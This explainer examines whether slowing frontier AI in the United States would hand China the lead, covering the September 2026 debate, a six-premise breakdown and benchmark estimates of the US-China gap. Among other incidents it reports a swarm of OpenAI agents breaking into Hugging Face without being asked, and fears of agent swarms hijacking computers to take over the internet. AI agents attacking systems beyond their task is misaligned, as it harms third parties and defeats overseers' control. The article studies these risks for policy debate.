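# Would slowing AI in the United States hand China the lead? Testing the objection to unilateral restraint

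## The objection and who makes it

The China objection to AI safety limits is that if the United States slows its own AI developers, China will continue at full speed and take the lead. It is an argument against unilateral restraint, in which one country limits its own developers without a matching limit elsewhere. The competition is over frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A handful of American companies build the strongest of them, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are some months behind.

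American officials have argued for years that slowing AI in the United States would hand China the lead. The argument became urgent in September 2026, when the heads of several leading American AI companies said publicly that their industry was moving too fast, and President Trump responded by citing China.

### The exchange of September 2026

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow how fast it improves its models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that, since about the summer, AI systems had been doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and he feared that this could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the result. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their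 own through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. The damage was small, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same inclinations and much greater skill might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He did not present this as a calculated forecast.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside their labs with roughly an employee's access, which Anthropic has unilaterally committed to do. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He thinks this would need government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Third, there would be agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it is possible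 and verifiable.

Rivals agreed within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that day that he too wanted to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) includes his full post and the reply "Dario is right" from Elon Musk, whose own lab competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the idea, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, while the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 people at the leading labs, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing down, should that ever become necessary. By September, Amodei thought it had.

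Trump replied the next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, quote him as saying that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that the government could put up guardrails, but he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not materialise. He was making two separate claims, that the lead matters enormously and that the dangers are overstated. Most of the executives on the other side seem to accept the first and reject the second.

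House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN the same weekend that "China will overlap us" if the government starts regulating AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he told reporters that a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed, would cost America its edge. He then added that companies could regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). It is strange to hold both positions, because if China would gain from a month's delay ordered by Congress, it would also gain from a month's delay chosen by companies. Johnson's view is consistent only if he expects voluntary slowing to be slight and easy to reverse, or if he objects mainly to government control. The second seems more likely, since he said in a speech earlier in 2026 that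 America would win the race if "government resists the siren song of control" (Fox News, *Johnson says US will win AI race*).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the shortest version of the objection: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause", quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He was speaking on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, so he was not replying to it. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* describes the event. In June he had already called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

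After the essay, Bessent told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". At the same hearing, he warned against letting the large labs write the rules that govern them, according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Stan's (2026) *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* reports that in early October he said labs must take responsibility for their risks and Washington would propose an incident warning system with Beijing. El Balad's Arabic account of the same interview reports him saying both that America cannot let the Chinese overtake it and that executives who want a slowdown should slow down. Johnson combines the same two positions and faces the same difficulty.

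The commentator Elliot Leavy went further than any of the three politicians. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by owning the open-weight model (one that anyone may download and modify) on which everybody else builds, or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspectors, tests before release and recalls of faulty models all depend on somebody staying in charge of the model, he says, and nobody is in charge of a model with open weights. He adds that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open model, three billion times in six months. That number measures popularity and is little evidence of whose best model is stronger, so it supports his point about open weights better than his point about superintelligence.

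Amodei accepts much of the objection. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, summarises him as saying that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow. In a sequel two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He and his critics therefore agree that a large enough slowdown would be a mistake, but they disagree about how large that is and how serious the dangers of not slowing down are.

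### How the argument developed

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made an early official version of the objection as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. It also declined to support a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russia and China to break their commitments.

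By 2023 the argument had entered the debate over regulating AI companies. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that May that careless regulation could slow American industry and let China or someone else move faster, though he also asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models. In July Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China's military was putting a larger share of its budget into AI than the Pentagon was. Wang was arguing for more spending, not against safety rules.

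Schmidt's commissioners had worried about a broad technological contest lasting a decade, but by the end of 2024 the fear had narrowed to which country would first build one very capable kind of AI. In June that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. He also wanted a comfortable American lead for safety, because a country only just ahead would have no time to be careful. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

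In a Wall Street Journal article in January 2025, Amodei (2025) and a co-author called for strong export controls to keep America ahead. The following month, the host of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, asked him how someone who had warned about racing came to hold such views. Amodei brought up the American bills that would measure and perhaps restrict AI risks, and said the argument against them, that China will jump ahead if America slows itself, is "absolutely correct."

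He qualified the remark a good deal in the rest of his answer. If the two countries are close to even, he said, neither can risk being careful, so America should use export controls to gain a lead and then use part of that lead for safety. He admitted that this might be futile. He also thought that only compelling evidence of danger would persuade two hostile superpowers to pause, and that no such evidence existed yet.

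By September 2026 he had come to see more value in slowing. He wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them would greatly reduce the risk.

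Most of these people and companies had something to gain. Altman faced regulation, Wang's company worked for the Pentagon, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that export controls hold back. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but they are a reason to check their numbers.

### What goes into a frontier model

Developers need compute, data and algorithms to make a frontier model. Compute is computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Data is the text, code, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, including the design of the neural network and the training recipe. The developer first runs enormous quantities of data through the network, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the data well. The developer then trains this base model further, for example by rewarding correct solutions to hard problems.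 DeepSeek built its R1 model this way from an earlier one, V3. Anyone with the finished weights and enough chips can run the model.

Better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching a given model quality. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this cost had been falling roughly fourfold a year, while companies spent ever more on the next model. This is one reason a country can be behind at the frontier and still build fairly cheaply what the leader had not long before.

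Methods leak and much data is public, but chips have to be manufactured and shipped. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that of the factors the United States can control, advanced chips and the tools to make them are the most significant in whether the gap closes.

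American and allied export controls act on this factor by restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower connections. Amodei recalled that developers found ways to train models despite the slower connections. The United States closed the loophole in 2023.

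Distillation lets a developer do without some of that compute. The developer sends a strong model many requests, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models. It becomes adversarial when it breaks the terms set by the model's owner. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of adversarial distillation on a large scale. Bloomberg reported that the agencies cited billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, across millions of requests. Bessent has called distillation a "polite scientific word for steal". That doesn't describe distillation in general, but it is close to what the agencies allege. Distillation is one form of fast following, which means catching up cheaply by learning from a leader's models, methods, data, publications or secrets.

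Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, strengthens both sides of the argument. The case for slowing is stronger because, if it takes hold, people have less time to notice that something has gone wrong. But there is also more reason to hurry, since the country that gets there first might gain a permanent lead over the other.

### What the limits are meant to prevent

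Some of the dangers arise outside the labs, where people may misuse a model, and others arise inside them. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei described cyberattacks as the danger already present, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had unsettled the security world. He expected biological risks to follow, with serious risks from AI autonomy perhaps not far behind. The autonomy risks concern misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and can do harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so a rule about public release would not have stopped them.

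### Four kinds of slowing

People use "slowing down" for at least four different things, and the China objection has a different force against each.

Testing and disclosure duties require a developer to look for dangerous abilities, publish what it finds, report incidents or let auditors in. Three of the five principles Amodei proposed for legislation in November are of this kind: risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Such duties take staff and some compute, but they need not delay anything unless the law requires a model to pass a test before release.

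A release hold keeps a finished model from public use for a set time while testers examine it. The hold delays revenue, but research can continue, and the developer's own staff may be using the model in the meantime.

Pacing means deliberately running frontier research below full speed without stopping it. Amodei asks for this and says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. Pacing is the vaguest of the four options. The July statement urged governments to pace "automated AI development", but as the Center for American Progress points out, it does not define the mechanisms. Amodei's November principles list pacing separately, after speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Those limits might mean capping how much research AI systems do on their own.

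A halt stops all training, or training above some level of capability. The 2023 open letter, which Musk signed, called for a halt of at least six months. Johnson's "moratorium" is also a halt. Halts can also be short and private. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused training on its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks before a limited release.

Much of the September argument confused different measures. Johnson answered a proposal for pacing as though it were a halt, and Leavy counted outside inspection as slowing. A measure with a milder name does not always cause less delay, since a testing requirement under an understaffed regulator could delay a developer by more than OpenAI's two weeks.

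To judge whether the objection defeats a particular limit, a reader therefore needs to know what the limit does and to estimate two quantities. The first is the current lead, which is the number of months since the best American model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The second is the remaining lead, which is the current lead minus the delay the limit imposes on American developers, plus any delay it causes in China. With both estimates, and a view of what harm a smaller lead would do and what harm the limit would prevent, the reader can say whether the China objection rules out a given bill or company pledge or only restricts how long it can last.

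## Writing out the premises so that each can be tested

When Bessent says that America can't pause because China won't, he gives one fact about China and leaves his listeners to work out how it leads to the conclusion. Most of the disagreement is about the steps he leaves out. In full, the argument against a particular limit runs like this:

1. The limit slows American developers.
2. China does not slow down by as much.
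3. The American lead therefore closes, or China moves ahead.
4. Which country leads decides something large and lasting.
5. A Chinese lead is worse than the danger that the limit reduces.
6. No other measure would protect the lead.

The conclusion that the United States should not adopt the limit depends on all six premises. If the limit slows nobody, it does not weaken America's position against China. If China slows by the same amount, the gap stays the same, and if the gap narrows from eight months to seven, America still leads. If America loses the lead but leading turns out to decide nothing large, the loss is like losing first place in any other industry, and Congress can weigh it against safety in the ordinary way. If the danger the limit addresses is worse than a Chinese lead, the limit is worth adopting anyway. And if tighter export controls would win back the lost months, America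 can have the limit and keep its lead.

An objector can drop premise 3 by making a stronger claim, that every month of lead matters. Aschenbrenner holds this view in *Situational Awareness*, and it implies that a limit would do harm even if America stayed ahead. The objector can also use it to answer the point about export controls, because someone who values every month will want both the controls and full speed. But the objector must then show that each month of lead is worth more than the safety gained by giving it up, which is much harder. Aschenbrenner doesn't believe that, since he would accept a six-month delay at a critical moment to make a system safe. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that many officials and companies do believe it, and he calls their view the "Regulation Sacrifice".

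### Which premise each rebuttal attacks

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the claim that limits slow developers. He estimates the cost of bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He puts the testing at about $25 million, on a training run costing tens of billions. People at the labs told him that the full cost, including delay and complexity, was closer to 1 percent. He allows another 1 percent for whatever campaigners ask for next, and concludes that a tenfold American advantage in compute would become roughly 9.8-fold. If the guess from people at the labs is about right, his argument works well for those bills, but it does not apply to pacing, which slows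 developers on purpose.

Other critics doubt that China would keep its speed. The newsletter essay *America First*, from the summer of 2026, points out a tension between two popular beliefs, that Chinese labs progress by copying American models and that they would overtake America if it slowed. If copying explains most of their progress, slower American models mean slower Chinese ones, with no treaty needed. The writer admits that this is speculation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question the same premise from another side, since they think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A proposal for a mutual pause, which is what most pause campaigners want, would bind China too, so the objection doesn't apply to it. (Whether China would sign is a separate problem.)

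In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that a lead in AI would have large, lasting consequences. They argue that AI knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. They still consider an American lead worth having, as it would be in any competitive industry. Their evidence also bears on premise 2, because if American breakthroughs pull Chinese labs forward, delaying those breakthroughs may delay the Chinese labs too.

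Rendall and his co-authors accept that China overtaking America would be dangerous. They list it as one of three dangers of racing, beside war and the loss of human control over AI, but they think the last could threaten human survival, so they mainly dispute premise 5. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has asserted that premise, at least for military AI. Arbel and Tokson quote him saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Others don't compare the risks and argue that America must race because China is racing. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, criticises this reasoning in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She imagines rival cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that the others will get the treasure first, even though the other cities' hauling is no evidence of what the horses contain.

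The usual rebuttal to premise 6 is export controls, which was also Amodei's answer to ChinaTalk. Alexander cites an estimate that selling advanced chips to China could cut America's compute advantage from between tenfold and thirtyfold to about twofold. A 2 percent rise in training costs is tiny by comparison. He also notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules support the chip sales. They may have reasons for both positions, but protecting the lead can't fully explain them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that closing the loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though Anthropic is an interested party.

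Abiri's own list has three assumptions: that a lead lasts (premise 4), that regulation greatly slows innovation (premise 1), and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer overall (premise 5). He tries to refute all three, although refuting one would be enough. As evidence that leads don't last, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. That does suggest that deregulating to gain a lead brings little benefit. But it also supports the objector's premise 3, because a short delay is enough to erase a small lead.

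### Futility and position

The slogan "If we don't build it, they will" covers two different arguments. The futility argument is that somebody will build the dangerous system anyway, so the limit prevents nothing. The position argument is that the wrong party will build it first, so the limit makes things worse. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists them as separate objections and describes the futility argument as the thought that, despite your efforts, "you'll probably just die a few years later".

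The futility argument would be just as strong if the rival were Canada, because it doesn't depend on who builds the system. It fails if delay is worth something in itself. Grace suspects that people who argue about AI risk tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay, and a rule that doesn't stop every dangerous project as worthless. Amodei claims that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and a reader who accepts this should reject the futility argument. American systems can also cause harm themselves. Better controls at OpenAI might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, regardless of what Chinese labs were doing.

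The position argument needs all six premises and a reason why the other party would be the wrong one to lead. Writing in TIME in 2023, Grace described the worry that a safer lab would pause and a more reckless one, perhaps in China, would take over. In a September essay quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei gives this reason and a second one. He predicts that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will run the alignment risks that American companies are preventing. Even if they avoid those risks, he adds, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. The worry about domination would therefore remain even if Chinese developers turned out to be as careful as American ones.

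It is hard to accept both arguments fully. Someone who fears Chinese domination has to assume that China could control the system it built. If any builder would lose control, it matters less whose lab the system comes from. Bessent's sentence fits either argument, so anyone answering him has to ask which one he means. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is plainly about position.

### The four theses about racing

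The research group Convergence Analysis published a related breakdown in early 2025. The author of the post, Mateusz, was examining the case for an American project to build an AI that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom coined that term for superiority great enough to let its holder dominate the world. Mateusz found four theses in the case for such a project, usually run together:

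| Thesis | Content | Nearest premise above |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | It is possible to build AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage | 4 |
| Beneficial US hegemony | Other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to get that advantage first | 5 |
| Practical | The United States can get it in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment | 4 |
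| Race optimality | Trying to get it is America's best bet even if rivals react by racing or worse | 2, 5 and 6 |

The table has no counterpart to premises 1 and 3, because Mateusz asked whether to start a race, while a legislator usually asks whether to pass a rule. A person can therefore accept all four theses and still support SB 53 because it costs only about 1 percent. Someone could also reject the idea of a decisive advantage and still oppose a long pause, if even a temporary Chinese lead would be dangerous.

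The race optimality thesis compares racing with America's other options, not America with China. Mateusz stresses this because an arms race can leave both countries worse off in absolute terms while one of them pulls further ahead. Staying ahead of China would therefore not prove that racing was the better choice.

Mateusz and Aschenbrenner disagree most about the practical thesis. Aschenbrenner's model is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or perhaps only months in a very fast takeoff, could be as decisive. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later Iraq war, where the United States was far stronger but failed to get the political result it wanted. Both can be right, since destroying an army is easier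 than controlling a country's future. The Gulf War is therefore better evidence for "large" in premise 4 than for "lasting".

### Counting in months

The first three premises are about quantities, and it is easier to argue about them with the remaining lead written as a formula. It is this reference's own bookkeeping, not an established measure:

**remaining lead = lead − delay imposed on American developers + delay caused in China**

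All the terms are in months. Suppose the lead is eight months, and a limit delays American developers by four months and Chinese developers by one. The remaining lead is then five months. These numbers are invented, and later sections deal with the real ones. Premise 1 is that the limit delays American developers at all. Premise 2 is that it delays Chinese developers by less. Premise 3 is that the remaining lead is zero or less.

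Many people leave out the last term without saying so. Amodei's rule, as Bauschard reports it, is that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead. That is correct if China loses no time when America does. But if China lost half a month for every month that America lost, an eight-month lead would cover sixteen months of American delay. The term could even be negative, if an American slowdown encouraged Beijing to spend more or sent researchers to Chinese labs. Zero may turn out to be the best estimate, but any value, including zero or one half, needs evidence. Someone who treats "China will not slow down" as settling how fast China could go without new American models to learn from has probably skipped this step.

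A second mistake is to treat any limit as a halt, as Johnson did. Grace counts several milder measures as slowing, such as moving money from risky research to safer work, or stopping one category of work until developers can show that it is safe. Even Bauschard, a careful critic, opens by crediting Amodei with the point that America cannot simply stop while China continues, although Amodei did not propose stopping.

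Forms of restraint differ greatly in how many months they delay research. If China carries on unaffected, a halt with no end date uses up an eight-month lead in eight months. Running research at three quarters of full speed loses three months a year, so the same lead lasts two years and eight months. Reporting duties that delay research by a week would barely reduce the lead. An objector who starts from a reporting bill and concludes that China would take the lead has usually put the delay from a halt into the formula.

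Comparing the dates of models isn't enough to check the formula. Four months into a halt, the best Chinese model might still match an American model released eight months earlier, so the lead would look unchanged. But the American frontier would not have moved since the halt began, so China would be only four months from reaching it, and those four months are the remaining lead in the formula.

### Lead in what, and to what end

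The formula is useless if people mean different things by "lead". Bauschard lists a dozen things a country can lead in, including benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and consumer adoption, and points out that the same country need not lead in all of them. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races. They think America narrowly leads the race to innovate, but is in a more precarious position in the races to use AI in the armed forces, to use it in the economy and to get other countries to adopt its technology. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they say both countries should avoid. They quote David Sacks defining victory as 80 percent of the world using American technology. America could win by that definition even if a rival had the best model.

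Even for frontier models, "lead" can mean the lead in publicly released models or the lead in models inside the labs. Delaying a release shortens the public lead, because customers wait. It may leave the internal lead unchanged, and it gives Chinese developers nothing new to distil in the meantime. An argument that starts with public models and ends with secret military ones uses "lead" in both senses.

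People also disagree about whether any country could win an AI race decisively. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that most technologies produce no lasting winner. No country won electricity or the car in a way that still matters to the balance of power. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, whereas countries without the first stealth bomber just had somewhat worse planes. He thinks AI resembles nuclear weapons only if it improves itself so fast that a lead of months becomes overwhelming. In that case there would be almost no time to correct a misaligned system, so caution would matter most in the same scenario where speed did. He accuses his opponents of inconsistency because they treat AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety but as a winner-take-all contest when discussing China.

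The accusation is fair against some of them, but Prasad and Welch take a position in between in *AI Race*. They call the contest an indefinite race, with no finish line and with reversals always possible, like the competition between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War. In such a race, being ahead matters at every moment. If China drew level but did not expect to stay there, they argue, Xi Jinping might move against Taiwan while he had the chance, and the effects of a war would outlast China's gain in AI.

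Arbel and Tokson also see no finish line but draw the opposite lesson. They say America can't win in any final sense short of conquering China or permanently disabling its research. They treat recursive self-improvement as the one possible exception, but doubt it because returns usually diminish and power and hardware would become the bottleneck. The Lowy Institute quotes the writer Dan Wang making a similar point, that America could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb and so might not keep one on superintelligence either. Anthropic, which wants America ahead, agrees that "race" gives a false impression of a finish line.

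How much slowing is acceptable depends on whether the race has a finish line. If it does, only the lead at the end counts, so America could fall behind for a time and recover. In the race Prasad and Welch describe, America must never fall behind, but it doesn't need the largest possible lead, so their argument permits any limit that keeps America safely ahead.

The six premises concern the lead in frontier models, because safety limits mostly apply to those models. China may well win in factories, drones or exports, but anyone who uses this as an argument against a limit on frontier training has to show that the limit would slow the United States in those areas.

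## Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones

The formula for the remaining lead starts with the lead itself, which estimates in 2026 put at between a couple of weeks and nine months. The gap changed during the year, but much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things.

Researchers measure the lead by finding the first American model that scored as well as the best Chinese one on the same tests, then counting the months since the American model's release. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On one set of hacking tests it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so China was four months behind on those tests. If no better Chinese model had appeared by July, the gap would have grown to five months, so a gap measured on the day of a strong Chinese release is at a low point.

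The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have today. The China objection depends more on the forward-looking gap, which is how long China needs to reach the level American models have today. The two are equal only if Chinese models repeat American progress at the same speed. In July, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) estimated both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Looking backward, Moonshot's new Kimi K3 was about five months behind. Looking forward, the trend line for the leading Chinese models was projected to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic launched it. Moonshot's own trend line reached that level in late December 2026, after about eight and a half months. Z.ai's cofounder Jie Tang had also predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos before the end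 of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

Forward-looking gaps are forecasts that depend on guesses about chips and talent. Most researchers instead publish the backward-looking gap, which is a rough stand-in.

### Epoch AI's comparison

The research group Epoch AI compared the two countries on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many standard tests of AI models, called benchmarks, into one score. Epoch estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply its scores rise with ability, then gives each model the ability score that best predicts its results. A simple average would mislead because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them.

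For each day in the comparison, Epoch took the best Chinese model so far and found the last time the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. It left out the first model from each country because neither was likely to be at the true frontier. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The longest gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

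When the data end in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released that April, so the gap was about eight months. Epoch had not extended the comparison by the end of November 2026.

Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, with an average score difference of eight points. This gap is a fair substitute for the gap between Chinese and American models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, while the American frontier models are closed.

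An eight-point gap and a four-month lag look inconsistent. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The lag is shorter probably because American models gained their latest eight points unusually fast, in about four months. A Chinese company improving at its usual speed would need longer than that to reach the current American level. At the rates scaling01 calculated, Moonshot, which gains 13.8 points a year, would need about seven months, and Z.ai, which gains 16.2, would need about six.

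### Why a small percentage can be many months

News reports often give the gap as a small percentage, but the figures clearly aren't on the same scale. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites 2.7 percent from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure and the 2 percent that Abiri cited in 2025 were both lower.

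Dividing the gap between two models' scores by the yearly rate of progress gives the lag in time. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI score of 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145.3, a gap of 8.7 points, or just under 6 percent. At 14 points a year, that is seven and a half months. Percentages can make a long lag look small. The original GPT-4 scored 125.8, only 18 percent below Gemini 3 Pro, which came out 32 months later.

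The percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 to every ECI score would cut the gap between Gemini and Qwen from 6 percent to about 3 percent, but the gap in months would stay the same. On scales that stop at 100, the leading models' scores also bunch together as they approach the top.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites both a Stanford finding suggesting that China had largely erased the American advantage and David Sacks's estimate that America was six to nine months ahead. The two claims are compatible.

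### The cyber estimates and Kimi K3

Several groups have measured the gap in hacking ability separately. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes AISI's two methods. The first was a set of 70 standalone tasks, such as finding flaws in software and breaking codes, on which open models were four to five months behind. The second put models into simulated computer networks. One simulation was of a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model was about seven months behind on it.

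AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. The result also doesn't show whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The distinction may not matter much to someone worried about autonomous attacks, since an attacker needs both the skill and the ability to follow a plan.

Other cyber estimates are close to these. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch's index to cyber tests alone and found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking task a model can complete had been doubling every 5.7 months, so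 a lag of that size means that open models manage tasks about half as long as closed ones.

Estimates for Kimi K3 varied much more. When Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, the company claimed it was comparable to the best American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce put the gap at a couple of weeks in the headline of *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

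Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose the benchmarks. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cyber skills, long documents or serious mathematics.

Broader measures gave these results:

| Measure of Kimi K3 | Months behind |
|---|---|
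| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| ECI, as estimated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, from trend lines through the leading models | 6.1 |
| Cyber, joint US-UK government assessment | about 6 |

The first row is an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles, mostly from coding and agentic tasks. The second row is a range because K3's estimated score of 155.5 fell between those of two American models released a month apart. The gap is 5.3 months counting from the weaker model and 4.4 from the stronger. The government assessment is second-hand, from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Froman (2026) interviewed in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. McGuire himself puts the overall gap at six to eight months. K3 was weaker still in mathematics, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard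 problems.

The month and a half is the odd one out, and it is the figure closest to the headlines.

### What throws the estimates off

A developer can train a model on public test questions, or on very similar tasks, and raise its score more than its ability. The review *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* found that GLM-5.2 did worse on tests harder to train for, though not excessively. It adds that distilled models tend to do best on benchmarks and common tasks and worse on unusual ones, so distillation makes the gap between Chinese and American models look smaller than it is.

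Artificial Analysis provided a partial test of this in October, when it rebuilt its index to put 60 percent of the weight on private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the best open model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Some of the increase may be because the new version also gives more weight to agentic work. The open model in that comparison was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released. The best models with released weights were 26 points behind.

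But training to the test explains only part of the Chinese models' high scores. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money.

The gap also varies by skill. On the rebuilt index, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among all models on one test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. But it scored 37 percent on HLE-Diamond, against 68 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63 for GPT-6 Astra. So a gap measured in one field shouldn't be treated as the overall gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, makes this mistake by presenting Epoch's six-to-seven-month gap in cyber skills as a gap in general intelligence.

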